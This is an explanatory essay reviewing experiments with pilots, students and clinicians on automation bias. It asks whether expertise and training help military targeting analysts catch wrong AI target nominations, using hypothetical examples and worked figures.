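# Whether expertise and training protect targeting analysts from automation bias

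## What is automation bias, and what do targeting analysts check?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The machine need not be sophisticated. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement. Officials believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it.

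Armed forces now use AI systems to propose targets, and they rely on trained targeting analysts to catch the wrong proposals. These analysts, called "targeteers" in the military, develop, check and document targets. A nomination is a proposal, by a person or a machine, to treat an object or person as a target. NATO doctrine defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means. The United States defines the word more narrowly.

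The software is a decision-support system, which processes data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that armed forces could use such systems at every step of targeting. They also question the word "support", because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases it appears to weaken it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top tier of operational headquarters, had licences for one such system, Maven Smart System. One Army corps used it to do the targeting work with 20 people, compared with 2,000 in 2003.

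### Two errors and the opposite fault

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong machine recommendation. For example, software labels a bus depot as a missile unit's vehicle park, and the analyst forwards the nomination even though the imagery on file shows rows of buses. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a clinic has moved into the building next to a target, but the software raises no alert, so the analyst does not look.

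Complacency is checking a machine less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An analyst who opens the source imagery for one nomination in thirty, when the software's record warrants checking far more, is complacent even if every nomination that week is right. Like many writers, Kahn and colleagues include this loss of vigilance in automation bias. The distinction still matters when reading experiments, because some researchers count errors and others measure how much people check.

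The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting machine advice that is right. For example, an analyst who has just seen two false alarms might dismiss a correct nomination of a rocket launcher, which then fires that night. Some studies call this "algorithm aversion". In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse".

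### Why attention moves away from a reliable machine

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained the results mainly in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Neglecting a manual task soon causes visible errors, but automation that is usually right rarely goes wrong while nobody is checking it, so people notice no harm from looking away and do it more often.

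Analysts can be strongly tempted to check less as the software improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds the fault if there is one. If 5% of nominations are wrong, an analyst spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each error found. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, that rises to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The analyst also has briefings to prepare and messages to answer. Shifting some attention to those tasks is sensible, but it becomes complacency when the analyst shifts more than the potential harm of a wrong strike can justify.

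Attention can also fail after the analyst has opened the file. In the bus depot example, the analyst might never open the imagery, might see the buses but explain them away, assuming the software had better information, or might look straight at the buses without noticing them. Only the first of these errors would show up in a log of opened files, which is a reason to be careful with any rule that treats opening a file as proof of verification.

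The two reviewers found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. If that holds for targeting, adding people to check nominations will not by itself solve the problem. But a course that halved the number of wrong nominations people accept would be well worth having, even if it did not fully prevent automation bias.

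Applying the results of these experiments to targeting is an inference. A long queue of nominations creates the same competition between tasks. The time available may differ, because in a deliberate operation an analyst can go back to a file hours or days later, which a pilot responding to an alarm cannot do.

### One nomination, stage by stage

The most detailed public account of the US process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), since replaced by later versions. It warns, in bold type, that carelessness in target development can, in extreme cases, harm the country strategically (Aftergood (2016), *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*).

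In a hypothetical case, software nominates a warehouse at the edge of a town as a rocket store, based on night-time lorry traffic and a phone signal. The building belongs to a food wholesaler.

In target development, the first stage, an analyst opens an electronic target folder and records what the building is, where it stands, what function it performs and why it matters to the enemy, with sources for each statement. Some of this work is bookkeeping, such as searching a national imagery database to make sure that the building has no existing record, but some of it is substantive checking. For instance, if the recorded coordinates do not fall on the building, the analyst has to derive new ones from a ranked list of imagery sources. The command then has an independent reviewer check whether the folder meets the standard and documents its claims properly, and the reviewer sends it back with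 comments if it does not. A fully sourced folder could pass this review even if it misidentifies the building, for example by recording a wholesaler as a rocket store.

Intelligence agencies then vet the target, usually the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Their specialists use the target's folder and the reports behind it to judge whether the supporting intelligence is accurate and how confident they can be in the target's claimed function. They normally have ten working days, or 48 hours for an expedited request, and sometimes less. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly advise commanders against skipping vetting but allow them to.

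In validation, operations staff and lawyers check whether striking a rocket store would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a senior officer with delegated authority decides. The evidence is largely the folder's description of the building and the commander's guidance, so the lawyer's opinion will assume that a building described as a rocket store is one.

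To estimate collateral damage, analysts look for civilian objects within a set radius of the target and record the distance and direction of the nearest, or state in the folder that there are none. This work can begin early in target development, but the full estimate is made at the advanced stage. In the invented case, analysts might correctly note houses 80 metres to the east. They would not list the wholesaler's own building as a civilian object, because they start from the assumption that it is the target.

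In the approval stage, subordinate commands choose the targets they want to strike from the validated lists, and a board merges and ranks their requests. The joint force commander or a delegate approves the result. Validation happens again at this stage because a target that is valid for planning may not be valid for attack on a given day. The questions now are about priority, timing and current restrictions.

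The analyst who develops the folder and the agencies that vet it are therefore best placed to discover the wholesaler. Later reviewers can stop the strike, but mostly for other reasons. More time does not necessarily help either. Staff must keep the intelligence on a listed target current, but they send the target back for vetting only if they observe a significant change in its function, and a wholesaler that keeps trading as before shows no change.

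The analyst and the agencies verify a nomination only if they test it against evidence that does not depend on the system that made it. That evidence could be a photograph of crates of tinned food, a trade register or a source in the town. Rereading the lorry traffic and the phone signal is not verification, even if four agencies do it. Modern decision-support systems make it harder to tell which evidence is independent because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe them, they link imagery, sensor reports, intelligence reports and even social media, and present the result as one body of knowledge. An analyst who searches it for confirmation may find only the software's earlier inference in another form. Reading through the system's reasoning is a poor substitute for outside evidence, since it is often hard to trace how a machine-learning system got from its inputs to its output, as Nadibaidze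 and colleagues point out.

Commanders may also adapt the sequence to the time they have, provided that authorised people still validate and approve. The pace of war can shorten the whole sequence.

### What "experience" can mean

People who say that experienced analysts will catch the machine's mistakes may have any of three things in mind.

Domain expertise is skill at the task itself. An imagery analyst with fifteen years' practice knows what a rocket store looks like from above, including the spacing of the buildings, the earth banks and the guards, and can use that knowledge to check the machine's label. Domain expertise does not include knowing that the software mislabels refrigerated lorries as missile transporters, and it does not help with a file that the analyst never opens.

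Experience with a particular system can either reduce automation bias or increase it. Much of the public evidence comes from cars. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who learned driver-assistance systems only by using them began to misuse or misunderstand them after a few encounters. They also quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who grew so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. This is a single anecdote, but McNeill had every reason to know the product's limits. People learn from experience where a machine fails only if they find out when it has failed, and targeting analysts are less likely to find out than drivers are. The assessments that US forces make after a strike cover the damage, the weapon's performance, harm to civilians and whether to attack again. None of these directly tests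 whether the original identification was right, although an assessment of civilian harm may expose a mistake. An analyst could therefore pass dozens of bad nominations over a year and still think the system dependable.

Training about machine error ranges from a briefing that the software makes mistakes to failure-exposure training, in which instructors make the machine fail so that learners experience its errors. It also includes the qualification standards that Kahn and colleagues recommend for what users understand about a system. A newly qualified analyst may have had plenty of this training but have little domain expertise, while a veteran who received the software last week has plenty of expertise but little of this training. An experiment that compares experts with novices therefore provides little evidence about what a course on machine error would achieve.

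### Why both kinds of mistake have to be counted

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Analyst A rejects 40% of the wrong nominations and 2% of the right ones. Analyst B rejects 80% of the wrong nominations and 20% of the right ones. A third analyst, who accepts everything, provides a baseline.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
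| Wrong nominations passed | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Right nominations lost | 19 | 190 | 0 |
| Share of passed nominations that are wrong | 3.1% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 951 | 800 | 950 |

A researcher who reported only the wrong nominations passed would call B three times as safe as A. But B ranks last on overall accuracy, well behind the colleague who checks nothing, because few nominations are wrong. When a machine is right 95% of the time, an analyst who accepts all its nominations is also right 95% of the time.

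Compared with A, B stops 20 more bad nominations but loses 171 more good ones, or between eight and nine good nominations lost for each extra bad one stopped. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the war. Approving a bad nomination may kill the wholesaler's staff, while losing a good one may leave a launcher free to fire on a town. Reviewers can return a nomination for more work, so the loss need not be final, but a mobile launcher may move before that work is done.

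Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to distinguish right nominations from wrong ones and a general readiness to reject. It measures the ability as d′ = z(share of wrong ones rejected) − z(share of right ones rejected), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. This comes to about 1.8 for A and 1.7 for B, so B is more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong. If a training course had turned A into B, the instructors could truthfully report that their student now caught twice as many machine errors, even though the student's ability to tell right from wrong had not improved. An analyst who rejected 80% of the wrong nominations and still only 2% of the right ones would score about 2.9, with 10 bad nominations passed and 19 good ones lost. To distinguish that kind of improvement from greater suspicion, researchers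 have to report both the wrong advice that people accepted and the right advice that they rejected.

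## Do experienced pilots resist false automated warnings?

Some of the earliest experiments on automation bias used airline pilots, who had years of practice and whose cockpits were becoming more automated. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick published the central study in 1998. They tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulator scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

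### A false engine fire

The event most relevant to targeting was a false fire warning, described in the trade publication Aviation Today. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While they were preparing, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available besides the message on the central alerting display. During the flight, that display showed a fire message that the other indicators did not confirm, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

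These pilots broke the rule even though they knew it and the experimenters had reminded them of it shortly before. They would have gotten full marks on a test of what pilots know about false warnings.

Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots also "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present, and used them to justify the shutdown. The researchers called this "phantom memory", and Mosier and other colleagues found it again in a study of flight crews published in 2001. If targeting analysts are prone to it, an analyst questioned about a bad nomination could sincerely describe confirming imagery that never existed. A log of the files the analyst opened would be better evidence, although it has limits.

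Phantom memory also makes it hard to explain the pilots' error. They may never have looked at the other indicators, or they may have looked and seen what they expected, and their own reports can't establish which.

### Could experience make things worse?

Mosier suspects that experience can work against pilots when they read electronic displays. Experienced pilots judge much of the physical world by recognition. They can look out of the window and know when to start descending, while a novice has to calculate. She argues that recognition is unreliable with electronic displays because two displays can look nearly the same but mean very different things, and only step-by-step checking tells them apart. Her example is an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed that the crew had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The panel would have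 looked right to a pilot who expected a normal approach, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the setting "−33" commands a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate.

The fire event does not establish this plausible account of how expertise might backfire, because all the participants were working pilots. Nobody knows whether beginners in the same simulator would have shut down fewer engines or invented fewer indicators. Experience gave very little protection against this one false message, but the result does not show whether more experience makes a pilot more vulnerable or slightly less.

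The researchers also tested whether making some pilots feel more accountable would make them more careful, and found no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they handled the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

An earlier simulation compared crews using three checklist designs, which Degani and Palmer (1991) describe in *Electronic checklists*: a paper checklist, an electronic one on which the crew acknowledged each item by hand, and an electronic one that sensed completed items and marked them off itself. Aviation Today reports that, in what appears to be the same study, 25% of crews with the paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with the self-sensing one. The difference is large, but only twelve crews took part, all from one airline. If the researchers divided them evenly among the designs, one of the four crews with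 paper shut down an engine, compared with three of the four with the self-sensing checklist. If the choice of checklist made no difference and four of those eight crews would have shut down an engine with either one, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about one time in four.

### Students with and without an automated aid

The fire study had no group flying without automation, so it could not show how many of the pilots' errors the automation had caused. Skitka and two colleagues made that comparison in an experiment with students, published in 1999. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

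Eighty undergraduates each spent a little over an hour on a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a map for points where they had to press a button, and monitored gauges that occasionally entered a red zone. There were 100 map and gauge events, or about one every 40 seconds. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave a false instruction on six others.

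| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid missed 3% of the six silent events, and those with it missed 41%. Both groups had the same events and gauges, so the difference came from having the aid. Students also followed 65% of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at an instrument they knew to be perfect would have shown that each instruction was wrong.

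The aid still raised overall accuracy by five points, but an organisation that looked only at totals would miss how little the students' checking added. The aid alone was right on 88 events out of 100, and the students who used it scored 88.7. They corrected between five and six of its twelve errors but got five events wrong on which it had been right.

Students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so excessive trust does not explain their errors well. The aid announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but students put both figures at about 82%. The attention theory predicts that they would use the attention they saved on something else, but there was no clear sign of this. Their joystick tracking was no better than the other group's, and they found the work just as hard. Errors were associated with a feeling of having handed over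 responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load the monitoring missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more false instructions (0.66). They answered those questions after the task, however, so some may have been describing what they had just noticed themselves doing.

### Not looking, or looking and dismissing?

Skitka then tested whether people follow a false instruction because they fail to check it or because they check it and discount what they see. Seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. In one, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

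The bias disappeared, with an average of 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly not looked at the gauges. If the same holds in the bus depot example, the typical failure would be an analyst never opening the imagery, and showing it beside the nomination might help more than urging the analyst to be sceptical. But the analyst's task is quite different from that of students choosing between two stated percentages. Imagery does not come with a reliability figure, and the pilots' phantom memories suggest that experts at least sometimes see support for a conclusion they have already reached.

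Students showed a different bias in two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, they leaned towards acting if doing nothing looked dangerous, even when the source recommending action was less reliable. Some of the pilots' shutdowns may have had the same cause, since pilots would fear leaving a real fire unattended. This matters for targeting because a nomination is always a proposal to act. An analyst who fears leaving a rocket launcher free to fire could approve a weak nomination for reasons that have little to do with trusting software.

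### A second person, a prompt and a short lesson

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether having a partner or receiving training reduces automation bias. In their experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One student in each pair flew, while the other helped to monitor and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told one group, as usual, that they could check the automated aid against the instruments. They told a second group that they must check every instruction from the aid. They also taught a third group that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

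Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, and the word "Verify" had no effect. Of the three kinds of training, only the lesson about the bias made a measurable difference, and it reduced only how often students followed false instructions. According to Skitka, students given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six false instructions, while those given the lesson followed 2.59. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably different from the usual group. Omission errors stayed at about 1.85 out of six in all conditions.

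The split probably arises because a false instruction gives students something to doubt. When the aid misses a problem, students will find it only if they habitually scan the instruments, and a few minutes of explanation did not create that habit. Similarly, a lesson might lead an analyst to question the software's label on a warehouse but not to look for a clinic next door that it failed to label.

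The fall from 64% to 43% in false instructions followed is a useful improvement. If it applied to the earlier example of 50 wrong nominations, about 22 would get through instead of 32. But the students took the test after the lesson and five minutes of practice, so we can't tell from the result how they would have done a month later. Skitka also doesn't report how many correct instructions students ignored in this experiment, so the trained group may just have become more suspicious of all instructions.

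The evidence from professional pilots is less encouraging. Skitka notes that automation bias remained a problem in a parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, where pilots flew in two-person crews. The simulation shows that a second professional does not eliminate the bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show whether one reduces it. Neither Skitka nor Mosier credits training with an improvement among pilots like the one among students. Eight years after the crew study, Mosier wrote that feeling accountable encourages checking and that other factors that do so still had to be found. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives an even more pessimistic assessment of training.

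### What later pilots did when they noticed a conflict

A 2007 experiment by Mosier and four colleagues suggests that pilots don't always simply do as the display tells them. Pilots had to diagnose a problem in an automated cockpit, sometimes from contradictory indicators. Mosier reports that they responded sensibly to contradictions by taking longer, consulting more information and double-checking more of it. When they had to diagnose the problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were right less often.

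So professional pilots do check once they notice that something does not fit. This agrees with Skitka's view that the weak point is the failure to look in the first place. It also suggests that domain expertise may help, because a veteran imagery analyst is more likely than a recruit to notice that something does not fit, and may then pursue it. But this requires the analyst to be looking at the picture and to have enough time.

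### From the cockpit to the targeting cell

All of these results come from small or unrepresentative samples, and the pilot studies used 1990s cockpits. Each pilot made only one decision about a false fire message, which is too little to estimate how often a given pilot would go wrong, or to tell whether a pilot who resisted the message was discerning or just slow to act. The warning systems were also simpler than current targeting software. A fire alert concerns one condition, which a pilot can check against a handful of known indicators, whereas a target nomination may combine dozens of reports and is harder to check against independent evidence.

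Because of that difference, the pilots' performance probably overstates how well analysts would do. The pilots had the contrary evidence in the cockpit, knew where to find it, and could check it in seconds. Analysts may have to spend far longer on a check that might be inconclusive. On the other hand, analysts in a deliberate operation usually have more time than a pilot, who may lose the aircraft by pausing to investigate a real engine fire.

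The pilots were experts responding to a rare alarm, whereas an analyst working through a queue of nominations sees a steady stream of routine proposals. The students did see such a stream, but they had no expertise in the task. None of these experiments gave experienced people a long run of mostly correct recommendations and counted both the bad ones they accepted and the good ones they refused.

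## Do experienced clinicians resist wrong machine advice?

An imagery analyst's job is more like reading medical images than flying an aircraft. Radiologists examine one image after another for signs that take years to learn, and software increasingly proposes an answer before they begin. Researchers have also given clinicians with very different amounts of practice a series of mostly correct recommendations to accept or reject, which the pilots never had.

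### Eleven years of practice against five months

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The researchers presented these grades as the output of an AI system, but they had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging gives each group's average experience with mammograms in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

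| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three points of one another, so those cases alone would not have distinguished veterans from beginners. On the 12 misleading cases, the veterans got between five and six right, compared with two or three for the beginners. The veterans made about a third fewer errors on these cases but were still wrong more than half the time. Dratsch found this surprising, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the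 study.

The moderately experienced readers did only slightly better than the beginners, but they had just eight more months of practice, so we can learn little from the study about how long protection takes to develop. The study included only five very experienced readers, so the true average for such readers could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 57%. Even 34% is well above the beginners' 19.8%, so the advantage is probably real.

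It is less clear whether the veterans were harder to mislead. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so each loss in the table combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Suppose that beginners working alone would have graded 50% correctly and veterans 75%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 30 points, and the veterans would have stayed ahead only because they were more accurate to begin with.

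Another result suggests that less experienced clinicians are more susceptible. When the wrong suggestion was too high on the scale, beginners scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards it, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the veterans. This kind of error is the more relevant one for targeting, because a suggestion that is too high is a false alarm, as is a wrong target nomination.

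### The same readers with and without the machine

A smaller study provides the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, to look for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) in 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. The program had raised a false alarm in ten of the scans, for example by marking a harmless loop in a blood vessel.

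Without the program, the groups were about equally good at dismissing those spots. Residents with a year or less of neuroradiology confidently rated them as normal in 19 of 30 judgments, board-certified radiologists in 18 and specialist neuroradiologists in 19. With the program, the residents' figure fell to 7 and the board-certified radiologists' to 14, although the second drop could be due to chance. The specialists' figure stayed at 19. Because the groups performed about equally without the program, the residents' lower skill cannot explain why the false alarms swayed them but not the specialists.

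This is the clearest evidence that experience protects against false alarms, although it rests on three people per group. A hospital might still want its residents to use the program, because they found 69% of the aneurysms working alone and all of them with the program. But with the program they also recommended unnecessary MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms, compared with nine without it.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding that the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Expertise does not remove this kind of pressure. A veteran analyst might recognise a false nomination and still let it through because they would have to justify overruling a system that the whole headquarters uses.

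### How much seniority is enough?

In another recent experiment, four or five years of training gave nearly complete protection against wrong AI advice (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

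The junior residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% when the AI's estimate was right to 45.3% when it was wrong, while the senior residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. On cancers that the AI had rated too low, the juniors chose correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. The seniors also seemed to notice the AI's errors. Their median confidence in its estimate dropped from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' dropped only from 4 to 3.

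These senior residents had far less practice than the mammogram veterans, who lost 36.8 points, so experience alone cannot explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from the tasks. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, which somebody else had already identified. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. A resident who knew what the described features usually mean could notice that the estimate contradicted the description.

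Differences were smaller among radiographers, the staff who take X-ray images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 students with 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three examinations of arms or hands, chosen at random from 21, and judged them before and after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21. Its wrong opinions lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified staff. Its right opinions raised accuracy by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among qualified staff.

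Ideally, experts would show this pattern, losing less from bad advice while still benefiting from good advice. The qualified radiographers also reported changing their minds less often after seeing the AI's diagnosis (19% of the time, compared with 33% for students). But the two groups' accuracy did not differ reliably, each person assessed only three examinations, and more than 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone.

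Seniority made almost no difference in the most realistic of these experiments. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctors then saw an AI recommendation for each patient and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had made the recommendations for two patients dangerous.

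The doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations. Those with at least five years in intensive care did so slightly more often than juniors, by four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 70% of juniors wanted a second opinion, compared with 28% of seniors. If asking for a senior opinion also counts as stopping the recommendation, the overall figure rises to 92%, with juniors at 94% and seniors at 91%. An organisation may therefore get some of the protection of experience by making it easy for inexperienced people to refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, provided that colleague has time to look at them.

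The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time limit, the dangerous doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool on new patients. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At those rates, analysts reviewing the earlier example of 1,000 nominations with 50 wrong would stop about 41 of the wrong ones and about 275 of the right ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, since the best dose in sepsis is often uncertain and they could prescribe their own instead, while an analyst who rejects a correct nomination may have nothing to replace it with.

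### Better judgment, or only more refusals?

Some of the evidence that experience protects against automation bias may show only that experienced people are more willing to reject advice of any kind, as Analyst B was in the earlier example.

The clearest warning comes from Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They gave real children's records to 21 clinicians, eleven of whom had completed their medical training, and asked whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read four cases, and for two of them software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis.

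| Software's suggestion | Trainees correct | Trained clinicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| All cases with software | 11 of 20 | 13 of 22 |

The trained clinicians did slightly worse than the trainees when the software was right, and the groups' overall scores were close, so looking only at the wrong suggestions, where training seemed a powerful defence, would be misleading. The study was very small, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's record stating that the child had autism. The software wrongly suggested that the child didn't, and only two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who worked without it. We therefore can't tell from this study how large the trade-off is between resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice.

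The same trade-off appears outside medicine. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI model labelled the examples, and 80% of its labels were right. The tutors followed fewer of the wrong labels than the public did, but they also overrode more of the right ones and were less accurate overall (71.2% against 74.7%). Both groups would have done better by accepting every label. When working without AI, the tutors had not been measurably more accurate than the public.

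Doctors can also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through difficult diagnoses. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

An experiment in pathology also varied how long the experts had to decide. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which pathologists routinely do by eye because counting takes too long. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, again with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten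 seconds.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, a pathologist switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In another 29, a pathologist switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. On this measure, switching to the AI's answer did slightly more harm than good. But the AI still cut the typical error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12.

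The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, where this error could not happen. It therefore understates the chance that an expert will accept wrong advice. If the error was possible in, say, a quarter of the assessments, the pathologists made it in 27% of those. The 7% could also overstate the AI's influence. Nobody did the second round without AI, so some of the 38 changes may reflect ordinary variation in the judgment of pathologists whose first estimate was close to 25%.

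Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 under the ten-second limit and 19 without it. The final answers in those cases missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under the limit and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and so widely scattered that the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure modestly increased reliance on the AI in general, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate outright).

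More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, which implies a gap of 0.18 between those with under five years' practice and those with more than 15. However, only two participants had under five years' practice, and the measure does not separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues caution that experienced people may underuse accurate advice. They also left the time limit out of their analysis of experience, so the study does not show whether experienced pathologists handle time pressure better than junior ones. And a countdown on each image only partly reproduces the pressure that pathologists and targeting analysts normally face, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

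Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% with a range of 6% to 11% that they take from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which included five studies of such reversals published between 1999 and 2006. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely, which they credit to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, although it too may come from the 2012 review. The 26% is a relative increase, which would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%, so it is not comparable with the 6% to 11%. The older figures describe how doctors used an earlier generation of software for tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, so they are a poor basis for predicting how often an analyst will accept a bad nomination today.

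### Why experience helps with some errors and not others

Experienced people can form their own judgment before considering the machine's. The intensive-care doctors had to, because they prescribed doses before seeing the AI's recommendation. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them, recorded 37% more glances at the AI's advice when it was dangerous, but no extra glances at the monitor or the chart. The doctors apparently did not recheck the evidence. They had examined the patient minutes earlier, so they could compare the advice with the dose they already had in mind.

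The order matters in other experiments too. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming a view, and decide more accurately when they form a view first. Beginners can also judge first, but their judgment is less often worth sticking to. Judging first isn't always necessary, either, since the neuroradiologists dismissed false alarms even though their instructions were to look at the AI's marks before the scan.

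It helps to form a judgment before seeing the machine's, but software that nominates targets reverses that order. An analyst may look at a warehouse only because software has called it a rocket store, and so already has that label in mind. A command could restore the order by giving a second analyst the imagery without the label and asking what the building is. That would take time, and it would depend on a skill that may itself fade when people rely on software, as one colonoscopy study in Sánchez's review suggests.

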